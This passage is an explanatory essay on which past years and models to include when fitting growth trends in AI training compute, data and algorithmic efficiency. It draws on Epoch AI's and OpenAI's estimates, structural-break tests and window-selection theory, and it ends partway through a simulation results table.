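# Which Past Years to Use When Extrapolating AI Compute, Data and Algorithmic Efficiency

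## What is extrapolated, and why the choice of years matters

Forecasts of AI progress often start with the inputs to training, because these have longer and cleaner records than measures of what AI models can do. The three most important inputs are training compute, dataset size and algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster collects past values, fits a growth rate to them and projects that rate forward. The rate depends on which years and models are included in the fit, and a modest difference in the rate leads to a large difference in the forecast within a few years.

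### The three quantities and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), in a model's final training run. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) excludes experiments and abandoned runs because developers rarely publish them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a large public database of AI models, estimates compute either from a model's architecture and training length or from the hardware used and how long it ran. The second method takes some guessing. For the 2022 paper, Epoch AI's researchers often assumed that chips ran at 10% utilisation, and often inferred the type of chip from the year the model's paper was published.

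Dataset size is the number of distinct data points a model learns from. Our World in Data (2026) counts each point once, even if it is repeated during training. For language models, the unit is the token, which is a word or part of a word. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7x per year.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It is the hardest of the three to measure because it has to be estimated by comparing models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.7x per year. The 95% interval for the halving time, roughly 5 to 14 months, corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3x to 1.8x.

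Compute and data overlap. A language model's training compute is C ≈ 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it processes. Growth in compute therefore already includes growth in data, and a forecaster who multiplied the two would count data twice. Efficiency can be multiplied by compute, which gives "effective compute". Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), describe it as the increase in compute that would have been needed to match a model's performance if algorithms had not improved. Hernandez and Brown used an early version in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), multiplying a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. They considered the 25-fold estimate conservative,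 because the gain for new capabilities might be 100-fold or more.

Ho and colleagues make the idea exact. They start from a scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

in which L is the model's prediction error and E, A, B, α and β are constants. They then replace N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the calendar year even when the real N and D stand still. Because compute is a product of the two, the growth rates add, g_C = g_N + g_D, and the doubling times combine as 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. The same rule joins physical compute to efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5x/year for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Combined with a doubling of efficiency every 8.4 months, that makes effective compute double about every 3.2 months, or grow by about 13x/year. A mistake in either rate carries over in full.

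Effective compute also has weaknesses. Heim and Koessler note that it depends on the chosen measure of performance, so a different test can give a different figure. It also reduces algorithmic progress to one number. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical case of an innovation that saves a factor of two in a model with 10⁵ parameters and a factor of ten in one with 10¹⁵, but still uses the concept as a helpful abstraction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old one using C. If f rises with C, measured efficiency at the frontier will rise as training runs get bigger, even without new inventions. An efficiency trend from the years of small models may then be a poor guide to large ones.

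### The log-linear fit

All these series grow roughly exponentially, so forecasters usually fit a straight line to the logarithm:

log C(t) = a + g·t

Here a is the level at the starting date and g is the growth rate. With logarithms to base ten, g is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) gained each year, and the yearly growth factor is 10^g. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly growth factor).

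The ordinary least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the observations:

g = Σ wᵢ · log Cᵢ, with wᵢ = (tᵢ − t̄) / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date in the sample. Models older than t̄ have negative weights, newer ones have positive weights, and those at the two ends of the window have the largest. An unusually big model thus raises the estimated growth rate if it comes late and lowers it if it comes early. At the exact middle it leaves the slope alone.

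Suppose there is one observation a year for seven years and true growth is 4x/year. If the last observation is ten times too high, its weight of 3/28 in a least-squares fit raises the slope by 0.11 OOM a year, and the estimate becomes 5.1x. The same error in the first year gives 3.1x. With fifteen yearly observations, the same error in the last year moves the estimate only to 4.2x. The longer window also cuts the standard error of the slope to about a third if one growth rate held throughout, and most of the argument is about whether it did.

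If a lasting jump makes everything from the fifth of the seven years onwards ten times higher, and growth is otherwise still 4x, the fitted rate is about 6.5x. A jump distorts the fitted rate most when it happens near the middle of the window, where a single odd model would have no effect.

The next table shows how far apart three plausible rates for training compute end up.

| Growth factor | Doubling time | OOM a year | Growth over five years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
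|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x/year | 7.0 months | 0.52 | about 390-fold | 5.8 years |
| 4.2x/year | 5.8 months | 0.62 | about 1,300-fold | 4.8 years |
| 5.3x/year | 5.0 months | 0.72 | about 4,200-fold | 4.1 years |

Epoch AI's analysis of a single dataset, running to May 2024, found three different growth rates for training compute, depending on the years and models included. The rate was 5.3x a year for the ten largest models at each date since 2010, 4.2x after about 2018 without two outliers, and 3.3x after about 2018 with them. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Five more years of growth would bring this to 2×10²⁹ FLOP at the lowest rate and 2×10³⁰ at the highest.

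The published error ranges do not account for this gap. The 90% interval around 5.3x runs from 4.9x to 5.7x, and the one around 3.3x runs from 2.8x to 4.1x, so they do not overlap. Both are bootstrap intervals, made by refitting the trend to random resamples of the data. They measure how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of models, once the analyst has chosen which years and models to include.

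Sometimes the choice of years hardly matters, but a forecaster can find this out only by trying several start years. When Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into its hardware sources, start years from 2017 to 2019 gave highly similar results.

### What "atypical" can mean

People who argue for dropping part of the record usually claim that some stretch of it is atypical. "Atypical" can mean at least four different situations, which need different remedies.

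A lasting change of regime is a shift to a new growth rate that persists. Epoch AI's 2022 study found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning took hold, sometime between 2010 and 2012, and about every 6 months afterwards. A single line fitted to both periods gives a growth rate that matches neither. Starting the window at the break, or fitting a separate slope on each side, avoids this problem.

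A temporary surge or lull in growth may leave the level permanently higher or lower. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5x/year since 2024. Fitting a trend to data starting in 2023 would build the surge into every later year of the forecast. It makes more sense to estimate the growth rate from the periods outside the surge and let the trend line jump in level across it. At the end of 2023, however, a forecaster had no later data with which to tell a surge from a lasting change in the growth rate.

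When one model is unrepresentative, the other models from its year may still be good evidence. The standard examples are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their training compute on simulated games. The analyst can remove such models, or use a fitting method that limits their influence, and keep the rest of the data.

A change in what is measured can look like a real change in the trend. Epoch AI used to define large-scale models as those at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average logarithm of compute in a two-year window, and later switched to the ten largest at each date. Applied to the same data from 2010 to May 2024, the old definition gives growth of 3.7x per year and the new one 5.3x. Choosing different years can't fix this discrepancy, so the analyst has to apply one definition throughout. Recent records can also be incomplete, because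 small models tend to enter a database late, after they have gathered citations or users. The newest year can therefore contain too few models and too high an average compute.

### An example: counting models above legal thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models they cover, so the number of models covered depends on how fast compute grows. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and lets the European Commission amend that threshold. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission had not committed to amending it by April 2026, although tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. In the United States, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold at the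 same level was about 100 times below the leading models, as reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026). Frontier training compute would take 2.8 years to grow from a fixed threshold to 100 times that level at 5.3x/year, and 3.9 years at 3.3x/year.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶, with a median of 81 (both ranges are 90% intervals). They first projected the total compute available for AI and assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release. They then assumed what share of that the largest training run would take, and divided the rest among smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

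Kumar and Manning choose which past data to use at nearly every step of their extrapolation. They drop everything before 2017, when the transformer architecture behind most current models appeared. They also drop 2024 because its records look incomplete, and remove the AlphaGo family as outliers. For total compute, they consider two growth rates, 6.3x/year from the 2017–2023 record and 3.4x/year from a forecast by Romeo Dean based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips used for AI. Over four years, these rates lead to totals that differ by a factor of about twelve. They give the forecast three times the weight of the record, which yields 4.1x/year, and they call the weighting subjective.

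They also show the results of other weightings. With a weight of 10% on the historical rate, the median count above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2028 is 64. It rises to 81 at their preferred 25%, to 87 at 33% and to 101 at 50%. The count changes far less than the compute does, apparently because their model produces a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within one OOM of the largest, however large that is. Faster growth therefore adds to the count mainly by putting more of those models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

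Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The near-term figure is similar to Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026. Notable models are those that meet Epoch AI's criteria for citations, performance, historical importance, use or cost.

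The forecast here is sensitive to the assumed growth in the number of notable models released each year. An exponential fitted to data from 2010 to 2024 gives 18% growth a year and 162 models in 2030. The count has fallen since 2021, but if that is purely a reporting lag, data from 2010 to 2021 are a better guide, and they give 25% a year and 310 models. A straight line, which adds three or four models each year, gives 68. The choice of years can also change which shape of trend fits better. Under the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, the straight line does better on data from 2010 to 2024 and the exponential does better on data from 2000 to 2024.

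### The main positions

Some analysts fit the whole record because they think it is easy to mistake noise for change in a short window. Others start at the latest structural break because, in their view, earlier growth happened under conditions that no longer hold. Some keep every year but leave out individual models they consider unlike the ones they want to forecast. Others leave out whole years, such as a boom they do not expect to recur or a year with patchy records. Still others keep everything but weight each period by how closely they expect it to resemble the future.

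## The case for using the whole record

The simplest choice is to keep every past year and fit one line. A long series averages out the peculiarities of individual models. Using every year also stops forecasters from picking, knowingly or not, a start date that gives the answer they expected.

Estimates of training compute growth based on short windows have varied widely. Epoch AI's 2022 study lists earlier estimates, including a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018 and one of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. The slower figure comes from Lyzhov (2021), who pointed out that the most compute-intensive model of 2020, GPT-3, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive model of 2017. A forecaster in 2021 could therefore have cited published work for growth of 11.5x a year or for growth of less than 1.5x a year.

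### How much precision a longer window adds

Suppose there is one observation a year for n years, and each misses the true trend by an independent random error with variance σ². The variance of the least-squares slope g is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances between each date and the average date. For equally spaced years that sum is n(n² − 1)/12, so

Var(g) = 12σ² / (n(n² − 1))

If σ is the standard deviation of the errors around a linear trend, the standard error of the fitted slope is 0.32σ with five annual observations and 0.11σ with ten, a reduction by a factor of about 2.9. Doubling the number of observations without lengthening the window would reduce it by a factor of only 1.4. The rest of the gain comes from the wider spread of dates, because an error of a given size changes the slope of a long line less than that of a short one.

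For example, suppose the true growth rate is 4x per year and observations scatter around the trend with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of two. If σ is known, five years of data give a 95% interval for the growth rate of roughly 2.6x to 6.1x per year, and ten years give 3.4x to 4.6x.

The formula probably makes long windows look somewhat better than they are. Models from the same year often share chips, methods and budgets, so they tend to fall on the same side of the trend, and such errors cancel out more slowly than independent ones.

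### OpenAI's 2018 estimate and its revision

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known estimate from a short window, put the doubling time of compute in the largest training runs at 3.4 months. Its sample of 15 systems ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to game-playing systems from late 2017. OpenAI's researchers picked well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate it.

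The researchers estimated compute in the same two ways as Epoch AI. They used a model's architecture where they could and otherwise its hardware, which they usually assumed ran at 33% of peak speed. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within about 7%. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is small next to the 300,000-fold growth they were measuring. The bigger weakness was that they had only 15 systems. Some exceptionally large ones (the AlphaGo family) were at the end of the window, where they have the most influence on the slope.

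OpenAI later extended the series back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. The longer series also supports keeping unusual years. Histories of AI usually describe booms and "winters", when interest and investment collapsed, but OpenAI found that these had little effect on the compute used to train models. Excluding the winters as atypical would therefore have discarded good data.

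In an appendix to its 2022 study, Epoch AI tried to reconcile OpenAI's figure with its own estimate of much slower growth. It split its data at AlphaZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind announced in December 2017. The table shows the results for all models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Analysis | Period | Models | Doubling time | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | 11.5x/year |
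| Epoch AI | September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2) | 9.5x/year |
| Epoch AI | December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months (3.3 to 7.1) | 6.3x/year |
| Epoch AI | September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.8) | 4.3x/year |

Using the same date range as OpenAI but twice as many models, Epoch AI found almost the same doubling time for training compute. When it added four more years of data, its estimate rose to 5.7 months.

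Growth over the whole window is slower than growth in either part of it. The trend line for the earlier period ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the line for the later period starts at about 5×10¹⁹, some 20 times lower, so a single line through both groups is flatter than either. Developers did not suddenly cut their training runs to a twentieth. Part of the drop comes from the very large models of 2016 and 2017, which pull up the end of the earlier line. Without the models that Epoch AI classed as large-scale, the drop is about fivefold.

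Epoch AI offers two explanations for the difference between its result and OpenAI's. One is that a single trend slowed after 2017, from a doubling time of about four months to about five. The other is that a separate series of much larger models split off in late 2015, and OpenAI's estimate mixed it with the ordinary trend. Without the large-scale models, the doubling time was 4.5 months before AlphaZero and 4.2 months after, so the ordinary trend did not slow.

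Epoch AI's researchers favour the explanation with two trends. They argue that it fits developments after 2017 better, since Lyzhov found that a single trend did not continue past that year. They also argue that a sharp rise in companies' spending explains the larger models. But they are not confident about the dividing line between the trends. They first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match.

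Separating the large models does not explain the whole difference, because over the full window the remaining models also double every 5.7 months, as the full set does. Someone who favours the whole record could explain the difference more simply as noise in the early estimate. The 95% interval around that estimate of 3.7 months runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the 5.7 months that Epoch AI found with more data. Thirty-one models over five years were too few to show that growth had ever been faster.

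### Epoch AI's 2024 report

The most detailed support for a single long trend is in Epoch AI's 2024 report, the source of the 5.3x, 4.2x and 3.3x rates for frontier models in the previous section. The report updates the 2022 study, increasing the number of compute estimates for notable models released since 2010 from 98 to 333. It finds that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x.

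The data come from a public database that Epoch AI began for the 2022 study. It now covers 3,731 models, of which 1,128 meet at least one of Epoch AI's criteria for being notable. Staff find models through literature reviews, conference papers, news coverage and automated searches. According to Epoch AI's *AI models*, staff grade each estimate by its likely error. "Confident" estimates should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. A long series can average out random errors of this size, but it doesn't correct estimates for recent models that are consistently too high or too low.

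To check whether the 2022 trend had held, Epoch AI also fitted the models released after February 2022 separately. The growth rate was 4.4x a year, close to the rate for the full record, but the 90% interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x. Over five years, that interval implies anywhere from 8-fold to about 230,000-fold growth, compared with about 690-fold to 2,100-fold for the full record. On a logarithmic scale, the short window's interval is more than nine times as wide. Most of the difference is because the full window is about six times as long, and the rest is because it includes more models.

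Epoch AI then tested whether any of three alternatives fit the full record better than steady exponential growth: a line with one change of slope, a line that could also jump in level, and a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising. For each line with a break, it chose the break date that gave the best BIC score while leaving at least ten models on each side.

The hyperbolic curve, the change of slope and the jump were not reliably better than a straight line. The straight line had a BIC of 1,352 (lower is better), against 1,355 for the hyperbolic curve, 1,358 for the change of slope and 1,361 for the jump. When Epoch AI refitted the curves to bootstrap resamples of the data, the change of slope beat the straight line 42% of the time, and the jump beat it 46% of the time. In cross-validation, which fits a curve to most of the AI models and tests it on the rest, all four had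 nearly the same error.

This is weaker evidence for constant growth than it may seem. The cross-validation error implies that a typical notable model lies about 1.8 OOM from the line, a factor of roughly 60, and scatter that large could easily hide a moderate change in growth. The best-fitting date for a change in slope was December 2018, with a 90% interval from November 2013 to October 2023, which is most of the record. A chi-squared test gave more support to breaks, with p-values of about 0.01, although such tests can favour a break too readily when the analyst has searched for the best date. Epoch AI says it cannot rule out an acceleration. For frontier models, which scatter much less, the same procedure clearly favoured a break.

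Using the long record also helps avoid mistaking a temporary catch-up for the general trend. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, more than twice the rate for all notable models. Epoch AI attributes this to language models starting far below the largest systems in other fields and closing the gap by about 2020. A forecast based only on language models could have projected that catch-up growth indefinitely.

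### When pooling gives the wrong rate

A forecast needs the current growth rate, but a fit to the whole record estimates an average of past rates. If growth has changed, the interval around that average can be very narrow and still exclude the current rate.

If growth changes by δ OOM a year from the sixth of ten yearly observations onwards, the slope of a line through all ten reflects only about 42% of the change, so it misses the current rate by 0.58δ. A line through the last five has no such bias, but its standard error is 2.9 times as large. Using all ten years gives a lower average squared error as long as δ is less than about half of σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each observation. With σ at 0.3 OOM, the threshold is about 0.15 OOM a year, so using all ten years is better if growth rose from 4x to 5x a year but worse if it rose from 4x to 7x.

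This is the best statistical defence of using the whole record. It requires only that any change in the growth rate was small compared with the noise. The defence weakens as years pass after a change, because the recent window gets longer and its estimate improves.

The estimates for notable models suggest that the average growth rate of training compute has risen. In the 2024 dataset, compute for models released from 2010 to June 2020 grew 3.2x a year (90% interval 2.7x to 3.8x), and extending the window to May 2024 raised this to 4.1x. A later fit by Epoch AI, using 428 notable models up to September 2025, gives 4.7x (4.3x to 5.2x), although the headline on the same page still gives 4.4x. The latest interval lies entirely above the one for 2010 to 2020. If growth had been constant and the sample consistent, the estimates should have converged as the window grew. Over five years, growth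 of 3.2x a year multiplies compute about 340-fold, and 4.7x a year about 2,300-fold.

The published growth rates may have risen because growth sped up, because the criteria for notable models changed, or both. The 2024 report counted a model as highly cited if it had more than 1,000 citations, while Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, part of the database's documentation, now requires 5,000. A model also qualifies if its training cost over $1 million or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Hardly any model from the early 2010s cost that much, so this rule mostly adds large recent models, which steepen the trend line. The published growth rates do not show how much of the rise comes from the criteria and how much from faster growth.

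More data helps only if the added models are spread evenly over time, as Epoch AI noted in 2022. Adding less-cited models at the same rate in every period would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones, so a larger database can produce a different slope.

### The record still needs a first year

The database goes back to 1950, but Epoch AI's main fits start in 2010. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, compared with every 5.6 months (4.4x a year) afterwards, and the earlier figure rests on just 19 models. A single line fitted to both periods, with one observation a year from 1952 to 2022, would give growth of only about 1.6x a year. Extending that line five years would give about 11-fold growth, while the recent rate implies about 1,700-fold.

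With the real database, the result would also depend on how many old models Epoch AI's staff happened to find. In June 2026 the database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after. Epoch AI took most of the older ones from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. If historians of computing added several hundred models from the 1980s, the single line would become flatter, even though current AI development had not changed.

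Epoch AI's choice of 2010 is a judgement about when conditions changed. Many accounts date the start of deep learning to AlexNet in 2012, but Epoch AI preferred 2010 because developers were already training large models on graphics chips by then, some deep networks were highly competitive, and speech-recognition researchers were adopting deep learning between 2009 and 2012. Starting in 2012 instead hardly changes the result, giving a doubling time of 5.7 months.

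In practice, people who use "the whole record" use everything since the last change they consider too large and too well explained to ignore. The break around 2010 qualifies because the doubling time fell by a factor of nearly four and there is independent evidence of new methods and hardware. They also leave out some models. The 2022 study dropped five of its 123 because they used far less compute than others of their time, often in new areas such as poker.

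Epoch AI's headline figure used to cover notable models since 2010, but its dashboard now leads with the training compute of frontier language models since 2020.

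## The case for starting at the latest break

Starting in 2020 makes sense if the growth rate changed lastingly around then. Older data would then reflect a rate that no longer holds, and adding more of them would only make a forecaster more confident in the wrong rate. People who take this view find the most recent lasting change in a trend, drop the data before it and fit a line to the rest.

The change around 2010 is the clearest example. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier growth rate would have expected training compute to grow about 110-fold between 2010 and 2022. In Epoch AI's 2022 study, the trend line for models from those years rises from about 10¹⁵ to 6×10²² FLOP, a 60-million-fold increase. More data from the 1970s and 1980s would not have improved the forecast.

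### The eras of machine learning

The 2022 study divides the history of training compute into three eras. The table gives its estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Era | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5x/year |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022, without the largest models | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3x/year |
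| Large-scale models only, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3x/year |

Growth in compute before 2010 roughly matched Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Developers could have achieved it by replacing old computers with new ones at the same price. Growth after 2010 was much too fast for that, so developers must also have used more chips or run them longer.

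Epoch AI argues for dating the transition to 2010 rather than 2012 because some systems had AlexNet's main features before AlexNet. Researchers had trained image-recognition networks on graphics chips by 2006, and by 2010 some networks had up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. The compute data are not enough to determine the date, because they show no jump in level at the transition.

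The choice between the two years hardly affects the growth rate, because the later start removes only seven of 98 models and leaves ten years of data. If the break were more recent, misdating it by two years could remove half of the data that follows it.

The evidence for the third era, which began with AlphaGo, is weaker. The largest models jumped to 10 to 100 times the compute that the existing trend implied, and growth from there was slower. Epoch AI warned that the slower growth might be noise because there were so few large models. The estimated growth rate also depends somewhat on which models count as large. For 2016 to 2022, three thresholds gave doubling times of 10.3, 10.7 and 11.6 months.

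The study lists four possible causes of the slower growth, and they lead to different forecasts. One is a temporary cause, the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when graphics chips sold for up to three times their list price in Germany and Austria. Another is that companies trained large models without publishing them, in which case the slowdown would partly reflect missing data. The other two, the engineering difficulty of splitting a model across many chips and the limits of companies' budgets, could last much longer. Anyone who starts a forecast at a break assumes that its cause will persist.

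In early 2022, that assumption would have led to a forecast of 2.3x annual growth for the largest models. Epoch AI now estimates growth of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020. The two samples differ, but over five years the lower rate gives 67-fold growth and the higher one about 3,100-fold.

### How Epoch AI searches for a break

The dividing lines in the 2022 study are based partly on visual inspection. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI used the systematic search described above for notable models, comparing a straight line with three other curves.

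One of them is a kinked line, whose slope changes at a date τ:

log C(t) = a + g₁·t + (g₂ − g₁)·max(0, t − τ)

Here g₁ is the growth rate before the break and g₂ is the rate after it. The two segments meet at τ, though a discontinuous line can jump up or down there. The hyperbolic curve has no break.

The search scores each curve by its BIC. For a least-squares fit, leaving out a constant, the score is

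BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

where n is the number of models, k is the number of fitted parameters and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the models and the curve. Each extra parameter adds ln n to the score, so with 100 models it has to cut RSS by about 4.5% to pay for itself.

The search then keeps the value of τ with the lowest BIC. Requiring at least ten models on each side of τ prevents the line from bending sharply to follow the last three or four models.

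Next, Epoch AI refitted the curves to 1,000 bootstrap samples. This produced ranges for the break date and the growth rate after it, as well as the share of samples in which the broken line beat the straight one.

The last step is cross-validation, which splits the models into ten groups and uses each in turn as the test set. A break that only captures noise should predict poorly, because the noise in the test group will be different.

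### Slowdowns among frontier and language models

This search found a reliable break for the largest models but not for notable models as a whole. The next table shows the results for two groups, each made up of models that were among the ten largest of their kind at release. The fits to frontier models leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them would make the slowdown look sharper.

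| Group and curve | BIC | Cross-validation error | Growth since the break, or overall | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models since 2010, straight | 222.4 | 0.53 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | none |
| Frontier models, kinked | 201.5 | 0.51 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) |
| Frontier models, discontinuous | 203.2 | 0.54 | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) |
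| Language models since June 2017, straight | 151.2 | 0.51 | 10.0x (8.3x to 12.0x) | none |
| Language models, kinked | 136.3 | 0.42 | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) | June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) |
| Language models, discontinuous | 135.7 | 0.44 | 6.7x (3.5x to 9.3x) | June 2020 (January 2019 to February 2022) |

Epoch AI labels the ranges inconsistently, giving the 2016 to 2019 range for the frontier break as an 80% interval in the text and a 90% interval in the appendix. The hyperbolic curve did far worse than a straight line in both groups, so there is no sign of continuous acceleration at the frontier.

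By the BIC, the evidence for a slowdown among frontier models is strong. The kinked line scored 21 points better than the straight one and won in 100% of the bootstrap samples. The result does not depend on using ten models. Epoch AI repeated the comparison with the AlphaGo models included, for every group size from the five largest to the twenty largest, and a discontinuous line beat a straight one each time.

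Cross-validation gives much weaker support, since the kink reduced the error only from 0.53 to 0.51. The random test groups contain models from throughout the period, so this test measures how well a curve fills gaps between known models. Two curves can fill those gaps equally well and still diverge when extended past the last data point, as curves with growth rates of 5.3x and 4.2x do.

The language-model break is more convincing. Cross-validation error fell by almost a fifth, and the date matches when language models caught up with other fields in compute. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier. Extrapolating from the full period since June 2017 would have overestimated later growth, and the error compounds quickly, since growth of 10x a year multiplies compute 100,000-fold in five years, while 5x a year multiplies it about 3,100-fold.

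Epoch AI's dashboard currently gives a headline growth rate of 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, which is consistent with that break. The figure covers the five largest language models at each date since 2020, whose training compute has grown about 10,000-fold. The 2024 estimate for the period after mid-2020 had the same central value but a wider range, from 3.1x to 7.3x. A short window after a break therefore becomes less of a problem over time, provided there is no new break.

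In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reached a similar conclusion using a different definition of frontier models. Lohn counted a model in Epoch AI's database as frontier if it used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line with a kink fit these models better than a straight line by 32 points on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a difference of 5 to 10 points already counts as strong evidence.

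The two analyses use much of the same data, so their agreement is only partly independent. Epoch AI also considers Lohn's definition more sensitive to outliers, because a single enormous model raises the threshold for every later model. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI looked at models that set a new record for compute. When it excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the records grew about as fast after 2015 as before, although each period had fewer than ten models.

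### The compute overhang explanation

A statistical break is a better guide to the future if there is a reason for it. Epoch AI suggests that AI developers had a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, meaning their experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. When developers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could expand quickly with small but fast-growing clusters of graphics chips. Going much beyond 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to obtain.

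If this is right, the fast growth before 2018 drew on a reserve that developers could use only once, so a forecast should exclude those years, however many data points they contain. Growth after the break would depend on how quickly companies can buy chips and build data centres, and could stay fairly steady for as long as they keep doing so.

Epoch AI calls the explanation plausible but says it lacks the information to tell what caused the slowdown. It is also cautious about the slowdown itself, because the estimate changes with the shape of the curve and how outliers are treated. Overall, it recommended 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for both notable and frontier models.

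Lohn attributed the slowdown to cost. He estimated from OpenAI's published results that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift a model's success rate on a set of programming problems from about 65% to 75%, and that a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%. He also noted that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models grew from about 250 days between the first two to about 1,000 days between the third and fourth.

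An exhausted overhang suggests that growth dropped once to a lower rate and then held steady. If companies were instead losing interest because each increase in scale brought smaller gains, growth should have kept slowing as costs rose. A single drop fits the estimates for language models better, since growth from 2020 onward was put at about 5x a year in 2024 and still is. But these estimates are averages over several years, so they could hide a slowdown in the last year or two.

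### Why older data can still help

Suppose the break is real and its date is known. Dropping all earlier data still may not give the best forecast. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, analyse this problem for regressions in general. They write the expected squared error of a forecast as

MSFE(m) = σ²·(1 + B + E)

where m is the first observation in the estimation window and σ² is the variance of the noise after the break. B is the squared bias from including data that followed the old relationship, and E is the extra error from estimating with a limited number of observations. Moving m back past the break raises B. It also lowers E, as long as the older data were no noisier than the newer ones. Soon after a break E is large, and a few older observations can reduce it by more than they add to B.

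They find that a forecaster should include more pre-break data when the change was small, when the noise increased at the break, and when few observations follow it. The derivation assumes that the explanatory variables are independent of the noise, which is true of calendar time but not of many economic variables.

The simplest version applies to a forecaster who averages yearly growth rates. If the noise is the same before and after the break, the best share of pre-break years in the window is

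share = σ² / (2·v·δ²)

Here v is the number of years since the break, δ is the change in the growth rate and σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth around its average, both in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. If the result is 1 or more, the forecaster should keep all the available years.

If σ is 0.3, the break was three years ago and growth fell from 7x to 4x a year, then δ is 0.24 and the best share of older years is about a quarter, or one older year alongside the three new ones. Including that year lowers the expected squared error of the estimated growth rate by about 13%. If growth fell only from 5x to 4x, δ is 0.10 and the formula gives a share of 1.6. Since this is more than 1, the forecaster should keep all the older years. With eight available, keeping them lowers the expected squared error by 56%.

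More than eight years have passed since the estimated break for frontier models in January 2018, so the argument for using earlier data is now much weaker.

Pesaran and Timmermann's formula is hard to use in practice because it depends on the true date and size of the break, which nobody knows. To see how much this matters, they simulated 5,000 series for each of several kinds of break and compared forecasting methods. The next table shows results for series of 100 observations with a break after the 75th. Squared forecast errors are relative to those of a forecast from the full sample, so values below 1 are improvements.

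| What changed at the break | Start at the estimated break | Choose the window by the formula | Average over many windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Small change in the effect of a predictor | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Large change in the effect of a predictor | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
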